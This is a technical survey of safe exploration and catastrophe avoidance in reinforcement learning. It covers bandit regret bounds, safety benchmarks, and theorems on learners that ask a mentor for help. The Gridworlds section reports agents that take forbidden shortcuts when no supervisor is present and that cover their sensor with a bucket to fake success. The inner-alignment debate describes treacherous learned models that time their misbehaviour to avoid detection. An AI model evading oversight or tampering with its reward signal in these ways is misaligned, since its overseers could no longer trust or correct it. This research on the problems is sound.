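The risk tolerance $\tau$ might be as small as $10^{-20}$, in which case a catastrophe is as bad as losing $10^{20}$ units of reward.

Ordinary regret bounds are useless here because they grow with the largest possible loss. For a standard bandit algorithm called Exp3, with payoffs that vary by at most $r$ over $T$ rounds, the bound on regret is about

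$$2.6\,r\,\sqrt{T K \ln K}.$$

With ten arms and a million rounds, this bound is about 12,600 times $r$. Since $r$ is roughly the loss from one catastrophe, an algorithm that caused more than 12,000 catastrophes would still satisfy the theorem.

In the first model, the learner has a training period in which catastrophes do no harm, either because they are simulated or because people only evaluate what the learner would have done. It must then choose a single arm. Suppose one arm causes an accident only when a truck has shed its load on an icy road at night. If the learner tests arms on typical journeys, it may need millions of tests to see this accident once. When rewards are between 0 and 1, the standard method needs a number of tests proportional to $(1 + 1/\tau)^2$.

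Taylor's learner also tests each arm on situations it considers dangerous, and corrects the results for how rare those situations are. It relies on a grain of truth assumption: its guess about where an arm causes catastrophes must give every situation at least $1/a$ of its true share. The number of tests is then proportional to

$$\bigl(1 + a(1 + \varepsilon)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the chosen arm may fall short of the best one. If $\tau$ is one in a million, $a$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, this is 144 instead of about a trillion, or roughly seven billion times fewer tests.

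The learner achieves this by capping the penalty for a catastrophe. The model assumes that at least one arm is completely safe, so the best payoff is never below zero. The cap is high enough to affect only arms whose expected penalty is greater than any reward they could earn. Those arms are worse than the safe one, so the learner can reject them without working out exactly how bad they are. Christiano commented that one could reach a similar conclusion by simply testing an arm repeatedly to verify that it was not catastrophic. Carey replied that their method aimed at a particular trade-off between catastrophes and reward, not at a zero probability of catastrophe.

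The second model has no separate training period, and an adversary may change the rewards and risks in every round. After choosing an arm, the learner decides at random whether to test it or use it. A test reveals the reward and the risk, but earns nothing and does no harm. Using the arm gives the learner a payoff that it doesn't see. The learner has to test riskier arms more often, and it always tests arms above a certain level of risk.

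Carey and Taylor proved that, with high probability, both the regret and the number of tests are at most on the order of $T^{5/6}$, and neither depends on $\tau$. Ignoring constants, that would mean about 100,000 tests in a million rounds and about ten billion in a trillion, so the share of rounds spent on tests would fall slowly, from 10% to 1%. They left the bound loose and hoped eventually to get close to $T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 tests in a million rounds.

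The theorem also implies a limit on the risk of catastrophe. With a million rounds and $\tau = 10^{-20}$, the chosen parameters mean that the learner never uses an arm with a risk above $10^{-19}$. Its total risk over all rounds is then at most $10^{-13}$, so in this case low regret does come with safety.

The guarantee depends on the learner knowing how often to test. Its estimates must never be too low, and their total can be too high by at most a constant factor. A single underestimate for a deadly arm would break the guarantee. Carey and Taylor acknowledged that such estimates would be very hard to get and would probably require a great deal of data labeled by people or simulations. Many AI systems have a safe arm, since they can simply do nothing, but a self-driving car in traffic does not. Tests may not be harmless if the system can escape its simulation. In later theorems by Benjamin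 Plaut and colleagues, the learner asks a mentor for help instead of running harmless tests.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

The experimental work followed a suggestion in *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues wanted a suite of toy environments in which a careless agent would run into catastrophe, but the dangers would follow enough of a pattern that a clever agent could predict and avoid them. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already did some of this, but an agent might learn only the dangers peculiar to one environment. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted the suite to include many kinds of catastrophe, both physical and abstract, and hoped that researchers would eventually build a single system that could avoid them all.

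In November 2017 a DeepMind team released *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of environments that covers eight safety problems in worlds of at most ten by ten cells. Each environment has a reward, which the agent sees and learns from, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers actually wanted. Christiano's learner could query the oracle about any number of invented disasters, but an agent in a gridworld gets no feedback on its hidden score.

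The two scores differ in five of the environments. In one, the agent loses 30 points of reward for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The performance function deducts the 30 points every time. In another, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, and both learned to use the bucket.

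The environment for safe exploration is an island where a robot has to walk to a goal without touching the water, which would break it and end the episode. The agent can always see how far it is from the nearest water, and it is supposed to keep that distance above zero even while learning. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times first. Neither could use the distance as a constraint, so they ignored it.

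Here the reward and performance functions are the same, and evaluating the finished agents would have revealed no problem. The failure shows up only in a count of the accidents during training. Leike and colleagues suggested that problems in which the two functions differ may matter more, because when they are the same, the agent has an incentive to solve the problem by itself. This result weakens that argument for prioritizing them, because the agent acquires its incentive to stay out of the water by falling in.

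In a further test, a bridge over a lake of lava shifted by one cell after training. A2C and Rainbow then averaged −78.5 and −72.5 points, where reaching the goal was worth 50. Some agents ran straight at the lava. Leike and colleagues regarded their worlds as minimal checks, since an algorithm unsafe in them is unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated. They added that passing would prove much less, because tests can reveal problems but cannot rule them out.

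### Safety Gym and cost budgets

In November 2019, OpenAI moved the tests into simulated worlds with realistic physics. In its Safety Gym, robots had to complete tasks among hazards. *Safety Gym* (OpenAI, 2019) gave the example of a self-driving car that could learn to avoid accidents without experiencing them. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, who presented the suite in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected more agents to train directly in the real world because simulators would struggle to capture things like interactions between people and AI.

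They also proposed a standard definition of the problem, called constrained reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward $r_t$ and a separate cost $c_t$ at each step, and has to

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t c_t\Bigr] \le d.$$

With a separate cost, the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward to subtract for an accident. The designer sets the budget $d$, and the agent finds the best policy that stays within it.

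This definition is much weaker than Christiano's. A typical experiment, as in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has a cost budget of 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1, the agent can spend 25 steps there in every episode and still be safe by this definition. It can also spend all 1,000 steps in a hazard in 2% of episodes if it has no accidents in the rest, because its average cost is 20. A budget is suitable for minor harms that add up, such as wear on a machine, but it allows a rare disaster for the same reason that a regret bound does.

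The costs in these benchmarks are mostly minor. In the tasks used for *SB-TRPO* (2025), an agent incurs them by touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe area, or exceeding a speed limit. Unlike the robot on DeepMind's island, which broke, the agent can carry on and do better next time.

### What the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 measure

Most current work uses Safety Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), it keeps the original aim of testing whether agents can learn a task without sacrificing safety during training. The newest benchmark in this line, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026), adapts some Safety Gymnasium tasks and adds others, such as walking under a low ceiling. Its simulator can run the paper's full set of experiments in two weeks, compared with close to a year on Safety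 Gymnasium.

They compared seven methods for safe reinforcement learning, along with an ordinary one called PPO that ignores costs. There were eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and a policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The results for PPO and four of the other methods were as follows:

| Method | How it treats cost | Safe, share of 24 tests | Highest reward among safe methods |
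|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 tests |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 test |
| PPOLag | Keeps adjusting a penalty to fit the budget | 96% | 2 tests |
| FOCOPS | Limits each change to the policy and bounds the expected cost | 83% | 6 tests |
| P3O | Raises the penalty after a violation | 71% | 8 tests |

Subtracting costs from the reward worked in 88% of the easiest tests but only 25% of the hardest. PPOLag was nearly always safe, but it usually earned less reward than some other safe method. Learning from camera images was much harder. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods Tomilin and colleagues tried with images learned anything useful, not even PPO, which optimizes reward without regard to costs.

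These figures describe the policies at the end of training, averaged over 128 episodes. Tomilin and colleagues report violations during training separately, in an appendix. Training lasted 500 million steps. If an episode has 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gymnasium, an agent could incur 12.5 million units of cost during training without exceeding its budget in any episode. The evaluation is also too short to detect rare failures, since a policy that fails disastrously in one episode in 1,000 has about an 88% chance of completing all 128 without a failure.

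*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to enforce a stricter limit, a survival constraint that applies at every step rather than to a total. To test it on Safety Gymnasium, the researchers had to convert the budget for a whole episode into a threshold for each step, and they judged each method by whether it met the original budget. A benchmark built around budgets can show only indirectly whether a method prevents single disasters.

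Another approach is to put a safety filter between the agent and the world, which replaces any action it considers unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that, with a suitable filter, an agent eventually performs as well as if it had trained directly under hard safety constraints. In the experiments, approximate filters greatly reduced violations during training and sometimes eliminated them, and the agents did at least as well at their tasks as those trained with standard constrained methods. This is good evidence that agents can learn safely without losing much performance. How to obtain the filter remains an open question, and building one requires already knowing a great deal about the environment.

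Few papers combine proofs and experiments in this way. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety found by November 2023. Unsafe exploration was one of the eight types of risk the papers addressed. About 10% of the papers presented algorithms with proofs, often without testing them, and the algorithms that researchers tested frequently lacked rigorous guarantees.

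Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe the same split within safe exploration. Methods with guarantees often struggle with complex tasks, and methods that can handle those tasks typically fail to keep the agent safe while it learns. Their own algorithm, SOOPER, is an attempt to have both. It develops the idea of trusted policy oversight from 2016. The agent starts with a cautious policy that is safe but not very good, perhaps one trained in a simulator, and before each new action it makes a calculation:

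1. Add up the cost so far in this episode.
2. Estimate the further cost if the agent takes the new action and then follows the cautious policy. Make the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty for everything the agent's model of the world is unsure about.
3. If the total is below the budget, take the action. Otherwise, follow the cautious policy.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 12. If the pessimistic estimate for a new action is 9, the agent may try it, since the total would be 21. If the estimate is 15, the total would be 27, so the cautious policy takes over. The agent does its riskier experiments inside its own model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in, so it learns to look for better behavior that doesn't trigger the switch.

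Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every training episode, and they bounded its total regret. The proof assumes a safe initial policy, known limits on how abruptly the world can respond, and a model with accurate uncertainty estimates. These assumptions are close to those behind safe Bayesian optimization ten years earlier, but SOOPER can use neural networks. It substantially outperformed other methods on Safety Gym tasks in both safety and reward, and it worked on a real robot.

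Even this theorem does not cover a budget of zero, which Christiano's definition of a catastrophe would require. The agent may try something new only if the estimated total cost is strictly below the budget, and costs are never negative, so with a budget of zero it would follow the cautious policy forever. A developer could instead count a catastrophe as one unit of cost and set the budget at one millionth of a unit. That would roughly limit the chance of a catastrophe in each episode to one in a million, but the agent could try a new action only if its model already assigned almost no probability to harm.

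## Later theorems on learners that ask for help

An agent that takes only actions its model already predicts are harmless learns little about danger, but trying other actions may destroy it. It can instead learn about danger from a mentor, a trusted human or policy that it can ask what to do. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that consults a person only when necessary, and Christiano wanted a worst-case limit on the number of days it performs badly. Since 2019, several theorems have bounded both how often a learner asks and how much harm it does between questions. They all make strong assumptions, mostly about the mentor and what the learner already knows.

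### Traps and a safe advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with an agent that has two actions. In one possible world, action A earns a point every round, and action B sends the agent permanently to a state where it earns nothing, which Kosoy calls a trap. In another, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only guess, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

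Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning avoid this problem, either by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes and comparing the agent in each episode only with the best it could still do. Under the second approach, an agent that is already in a trap incurs no further regret for being there. Kosoy pointed out that algorithms with such guarantees across enough kinds of environment eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is unacceptable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot that nobody can train reliably in simulation.

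In Kosoy's model, the agent can delegate any decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place. The agent sees what the advisor did and what happened next. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least some small probability $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is best in the long term. This allows a safe but mediocre advisor. If none of the available actions is dangerous, even an advisor who acts at random will do, and an agent that always delegated would earn very little. The agent therefore has to become better than its advisor:

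1. Keep a list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor's habits, and a probability for each hypothesis.
2. Pick one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities. For a fixed number of rounds, follow the policy that would be best if it were true, then pick again.
3. Before each action, check whether any hypothesis on the list implies that the advisor would never take it. If one does, delegate.
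4. Update the probabilities after every round, and drop any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

Step 3 works because the advisor takes only safe actions. Suppose the agent considers both worlds possible and wants to take action A. In the second world A leads to the trap, so the advisor would never take it there, and the agent delegates. If the advisor then takes A, the agent can rule out the second world after this one delegation and safely take A by itself from then on.

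Kosoy's agent multiplies rewards by a factor $\gamma < 1$ for each round of delay, so it effectively looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds ahead. Leaving out constants, the number of delegations grows as the fourth root of this horizon, and the average loss per round shrinks at the same rate. For a horizon of 100 million rounds, that would be about 100 delegations and an average loss per round of 1% of the highest possible reward.

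The constants are large, however. The bound on the loss includes a factor of $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so even if all the other constants were 1, the theorem would guarantee nothing until the horizon exceeded a trillion rounds. The theorem also covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. It shows that the agent is unlikely to drop the true hypothesis after a run of misleading observations and then enter a trap, but this can still happen.

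The condition that the advisor never enters a trap is also strict. A human who makes a fatal mistake once in a million decisions violates it, and the agent could then no longer assume that any action the advisor might take is safe.

### Copying a demonstrator's probabilities

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) handles rare slips by having the learner copy how likely the mentor, here called the demonstrator, is to take each action. The learner aims only for events to unfold as they would if the demonstrator made every decision, and does not try to do better.

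Earlier theorems on imitation assumed a world that restarts. Cohen and colleagues compared this to a driving agent that gets a new car every time it crashes. They wanted a theorem for cases such as a software salesperson who emails potential clients, where nobody can restart a relationship that has gone wrong. Their learner has no separate training phase and acts in a world that never resets:

1. Start with a countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Update the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.
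2. Select the plausible models. A model is plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier models.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Take the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, let the demonstrator choose.

Suppose a learner has two plausible models of a driver at a junction. In one, the driver turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, and in the other, 50% each way. The learner turns left with 50% probability, turns right with 30%, and asks for help with 20%. If both models had given 70% and 30%, it would not have asked. The learner can therefore tell a demonstrator who behaves randomly from one it doesn't yet understand, which Christiano could not do with an opaque predictor.

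Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by deciding which of four features, such as a Michelin star, each restaurant should have. The learner has 531,441 models of how often the employee asks for each feature. A client leaves if the recommendations no longer fit their tastes. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation. The learner asked the employee an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

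### The imitation theorems

The first result concerns the learner's chance of wrongly ruling out the truth. If the true model starts with weight $w$, it remains plausible forever with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

This holds because, under Bayes' rule, the inverse of the true model's weight does not rise on average when that model generates the data. This inverse starts at $1/w$, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. In the travel agency, $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$ and each model started with a weight of about two in a million, so the chance of losing the true model was at most about five in a billion.

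As long as the true model remains plausible, the learner's own probability for any action is no higher than the demonstrator's. The learner asks for help with probability $\theta$, and the demonstrator may then choose the same action, which adds at most $\theta$ times the demonstrator's probability. Any action is therefore at most $1 + \theta$ times as likely as if the demonstrator acted alone. If $\theta$ were 1% on each of 100 steps, a bad event would be at most $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, times as likely.

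The learner must therefore ask less and less often. Cohen and colleagues proved that the sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities has an expected value of at most

$$s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. A finite sum means that questions become rarer, although they may never stop. But the limit itself is enormous. For the travel agency it is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, when the sum for 32,768 steps could not exceed 32,768 even if the learner asked every time. The experiment worked far better than the theorem required.

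The final theorem bounds the probability of a bad event under the learner when that event was very unlikely under the demonstrator. The bound falls as the demonstrator's probability falls, but very slowly. In an unusually easy case, there are two actions, the true model starts with half the weight, and $\alpha$ is a hundredth of that. Even then, over 1,000 steps, the bound is below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-42{,}800}$, which is far rarer than an event the demonstrator would cause once in a billion years. The theorem therefore mainly proves that such imitation is possible in principle.

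Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as the fourth power of $1/w$, and Cohen and colleagues did not know whether this was necessary. They had no general advice on choosing $\alpha$, which requires an estimate of $w$. The learner's list must also include the true model of the demonstrator, a requirement they called infeasible in many realistic settings. They thought it plausible that a close approximation would be enough if it also made the bad events unlikely, but they did not prove it.

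### The debate over a "formal solution"

In February 2021, Cohen announced the theorem on the AI Alignment Forum in a post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The post discussed the worry that training may produce a "mesa-optimizer", a learned model with aims of its own, which is the type of bad hypothesis that had concerned Christiano in 2016. Cohen wrote that the new method limits what such a model can accomplish, because the system asks for help whenever plausible models disagree. He added that eliminating these models in practice might still be hard.

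Christiano replied that the system might have to ask an unacceptable number of questions. In his example, there are $N$ decisions and $N$ models of a deterministic person, one of which is correct. On one decision, all the bad models predict the same catastrophic action, and nobody knows in advance which decision that is. On each of the other $N-1$ decisions, a different bad model makes a wrong prediction, while the rest predict the right action. One model therefore differs from the rest on every decision, and the system can't tell whether it is the correct one, so it has to ask every time.

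If the true model's share of the prior is $1/N$, the learner asks about $N$ questions. Christiano thought the share for a correct model of a person was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$. At that share, the mixture bound, which limits a predictor's total loss, would allow $10^{14}$ bits of loss. That is already a lot, but the learner would need to ask about $2^{10^{14}}$ questions, more than any person could answer.

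Cohen accepted the conclusion and said his own bound was even worse, but called the situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world. If the system's first observation were a paragraph of text, most of the wrong models would predict some other text. That one observation would rule out at least half of them, and for a while the number of questions needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of wrong models. The remaining models could all predict the person correctly. The deciding factor from then on would be the weight of the treacherous models relative to the honest one.

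The two disagreed about how such models would behave. Cohen expected them to misbehave at the same moments, because they would have much more to gain at some moments than at others, so a single question would expose many of them. The models would do better as a group if they spread out their attempts, but no single model had a reason to choose a worse moment to help the others. He compared them to firms that compete until nobody makes a profit. Christiano answered that a competent model would avoid a moment when the system was almost certain to ask, just as firms that can sell in many countries don't all crowd into the one where competition has already removed the profit.

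They also disagreed about which models would have more weight initially. Cohen thought the honest model was probably simpler, because a treacherous one has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a short program can sometimes produce a longer one, so the honest model might not have the shorter description even if the treacherous one contained it. He would not be surprised if, for models a trillion bits long, an honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which would give the treacherous model $2^{100}$ times the weight. Cohen pointed out that refuting one such model would still take only one question, so the ratio matters only if the weight is divided among many models.

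### Kosoy's shorter list of questions

Kosoy proposed an algorithm in the comments that asks fewer questions by assuming a limit on the malign models. The algorithm assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, that all the malign models together weigh at most $\varepsilon$, and that every answer is 0 or 1. The system first discards every model that weighs less than $\delta$. It then gives an answer if the remaining models that support it outweigh those that disagree by more than $\varepsilon$, since the malign models alone could not produce such a lead. It also answers if no remaining model disagrees, and asks in all other cases.

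Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000 and $\delta$ is one in 100,000. At first, the system asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. After about 10 questions the total is down to $\varepsilon$. That leaves room for at most 100 models of weight $\delta$, and each further question eliminates at least one. The total is about 110 questions, compared with up to 100,000 if the system had to ask about every disagreement. In general, the number is of the order of

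$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for Bayesian predictors when the person behaves deterministically. He expected about $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$ questions if the person behaves randomly, since a malign model can then make small changes to the probabilities that are hard to detect. Cohen was less sure that extending the result to random behavior was routine, because error probabilities that fall as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach zero but have an infinite sum.

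Christiano still saw three obstacles. First, he gave significant probability to $\varepsilon/\delta$ being $2^{100}$ or more. Second, a neural network seems more like a single highly probable model than a list of them, and keeping enough alternatives might multiply the computation needed for every prediction by $\varepsilon/\delta$. Kosoy hoped that developers could avoid this, for instance by training a second network to make the opposite prediction and seeing how easily it fitted the data. Third, Christiano worried about waiting for answers. If many aligned systems met the same ambiguity, they might all stop and ask at once, which could itself be dangerous.

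### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The formula for the number of questions still assumes that the true model is on the list. Christiano thought the theory would have to do without this assumption, and was unsure whether infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy was helping to develop, could do so. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Alexander Appel and Kosoy, proves regret bounds for a related type of learner. Each of this learner's hypotheses gives a set of probability distributions for the result of each decision, rather than one exact distribution. The true distribution can be a different member of the set each time, even one picked by an adversary.

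For the travel agency, an ordinary hypothesis might be that a client wants vegetarian options two thirds of the time. One of the new kind might be that the figure lies between 50% and 80% and can vary in any way within that range. A learner could use the second hypothesis without knowing what makes the client's tastes change.

Realizability now requires only that the world stay within the set that some hypothesis allows, a much weaker condition. But the learner is now compared with the best reward it could have guaranteed in the worst case that the correct hypothesis allows. A hypothesis that allows everything is always true, but the reward it guarantees may be worthless. Appel and Kosoy do not address how much computation the learner needs, and because they bound regret, their theorem may still permit an isolated disaster.

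### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the objective itself. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to the loss of control over an AI system. In each round $t$, the learner receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability that no catastrophe happens in that round, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product

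$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T.$$

Suppose an AI surgeon has to perform 100 operations. The table compares a human mentor with two learners:

| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe in each operation | Sum of payoffs | Product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | 99.99% every time | 99.99 | 99.0% |
| First learner | 99% every time | 99 | 36.6% |
| Second learner | 100% in 99 operations, 0% in the other | 99 | 0% |

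Ordinary regret is calculated from the sum of payoffs, so it is 0.99 for both learners, even though the first has a better than one in three chance of avoiding disaster and the second has no chance. Plaut and colleagues instead define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the learner's. This regret is about 1 for the first learner and infinite for the second.

Plaut and colleagues also require much less regret than usual, with the total approaching zero as the planned number of rounds grows. Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds. Its total regret is about 100, the square root of the number of rounds, which would normally count as a good result, but its chance of surviving every round is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. The learner can meet the stricter requirement because it knows the number of rounds in advance and is more careful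 from the start when there are more of them.

The learner never sees the payoffs, because one can observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. The mentor may be imperfect, but the theorem compares the learner with that mentor, so a learner with a careless mentor may be careless too. Plaut and colleagues argue that perhaps nobody should use AI for an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

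### Why rare questions may not be enough

The learner needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the learner uses the mentor's action for input $x'$ on a different input $x$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. For example, if a doctor says that a patient can ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the patient can probably ignore a similar 3.1 mm spot too.

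Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, any algorithm must either keep asking the mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe on some problem where the mentor never would.

To see why, suppose that the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and that $L$ is 1. Suppose also that this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and that in each section one of two actions is safe. The other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action is chosen at random for each section, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the rest.

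If the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections. About 900,000 of the inputs fall in these sections, and the learner chooses the dangerous action on about half of those inputs. Each of these choices carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the learner's chance of surviving all 450,000 is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000. More sections would lower the risk of each mistake, so the number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. There is always such a number if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

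### Few mistakes, each with a small cost

The mentor in this example can follow any pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force. This condition excludes even some simple classes, such as thresholds at any point between 0 and 1.

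The alternative is to require the class to have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of labels, and it is 1 for thresholds. Under this requirement, the adversary can only choose a distribution that is not too concentrated on any small set, rather than exact inputs.

The algorithm has two parts:

1. Run a standard online learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action, and ask the mentor in a random share of the rounds to keep it accurate.
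2. Before taking the predicted action, find the most similar earlier input for which the mentor recommended that action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor.

The first part limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and the second limits how much risk each mistake adds, because the mentor chose the same action for some nearby input. The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the most risk that any one mistake adds. This product approaches zero if the learner asks enough questions.

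The rates depend on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. They are easiest to see in Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a paper that proves the same result in a more general way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of rounds in which the learner asks is

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)},$$

and the regret shrinks at the same rate. Suppose an input has one dimension, such as the size of a spot, and there are 100 million rounds. The learner asks at random about a million times and makes roughly 100 mistakes. It trusts an earlier answer only within a distance of 0.0001, so with $L = 1$ the mistakes add a total risk of about 1%. With more dimensions, similar inputs are much harder to come by:

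| Dimensions | Share of questions in 100 million rounds | Rounds until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 5% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 43% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 91% | $10^{404}$ |

Even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions if each pixel counts as one. A good summary might need far fewer, but someone has to find it. The learner does not need to know the summary or the value of $L$, as long as it has a reliable measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an out-of-distribution detector might provide this measure. The early detectors struggled to tell blog posts from newspaper text, and a detector that wrongly treats a forged payment order as familiar would remove the protection.

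The method does not need Bayesian probabilities for every possible world, so it applies more broadly than the approaches of Kosoy and Cohen. It still requires realizability, meaning that the mentor's policy must be in the known class. The 2025 algorithm's computing time also grows with the length of a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and that list can be very long.

Local generalization is also essential. Without it, every departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid all mistakes, much like a KWIK learner. Plaut and colleagues proved that no algorithm that rarely asks for help can do this for all classes of finite VC dimension, even if the adversary cannot choose exact inputs.

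### Earning rewards as well

People want an agent to be useful as well as to avoid catastrophe. A delivery robot that does nothing may be safe, but it delivers no packages. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their 2025 paper by asking whether a learner could also earn high rewards when some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt. Their follow-up with Juan Liévano-Karim, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, proves that it can.

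This theorem uses a stricter comparison than the episodic bounds that Kosoy criticized. The agent and the mentor start in the same state, then follow separate paths. If the agent falls into a trap on the first day and the mentor does not, the agent's regret includes all the reward the mentor later receives. Plaut and colleagues proved that the average regret per round and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both approach zero, even if there are infinitely many states and the agent never sees the same one twice.

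The proof does not change the algorithm that avoids catastrophes. The agent never sees its payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever they are, and the earlier guarantee holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues could therefore choose payoffs that describe how likely the agent is to move into particular states. An agent that does well on all of these has to reach roughly the same states as its mentor, and so earn roughly the same rewards.

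This agent may never do much better than its mentor, whereas Kosoy's can become nearly optimal even with a mediocre advisor. But Kosoy's theorem requires a finite list of hypotheses and an advisor who never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues wrote that they may be the first to prove that an agent can earn high rewards and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous environment that never resets. The dependence on dimensions remains, so becoming self-sufficient could take an astronomically long time.

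### Learning when no one can answer

A mentor may not be available for every AI system, or may arrive too late. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that can't ask for help but can abstain. In each round it receives an input and either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier, which can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The learner can find out what committing does only by trying it, whereas in the earlier bandit models of Taylor and Carey, which also had a safe option, it could test the other options harmlessly.

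Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy works on the most familiar kind of input, and that its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that kind of input, so the possible loss grows with distance.

They first proved that a learner has to take this distance into account. Suppose an input is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance, a learner that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss in that round. Standard bandit algorithms have this problem because they begin by trying every option at least once.

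Their own algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar inputs and always abstains outside it. It divides the space inside into small regions and commits in each region until it has enough evidence that committing does harm there. It can make mistakes, but the boundary limits how bad they are. If the boundary is at distance 5 and $L$ is 2, no single commitment can have an expected loss greater than 10. The boundary is farther out when more rounds are planned, so a longer run allows larger individual losses. If the inputs are i.i.d. from any fixed distribution, the average regret per round approaches zero.

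The user must still be able to survive a loss of 10. The bound limits average regret but, unlike the theorems with a mentor, does not guarantee that the total chance of catastrophe approaches zero. The learner also needs a safe way to do nothing.

Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can guarantee low regret when every input is unfamiliar. Suppose a learner faces 1,000 rounds, all with inputs at distance 1,000, and $L$ is 1. Committing might earn 1 point every time or lose 999 points every time, with equal probability. If the learner never commits, it gives up an average of 500 points. If it commits even once, it risks an average loss of 499.5 points. Liaw and Plaut advise abstaining in every round in such a case.

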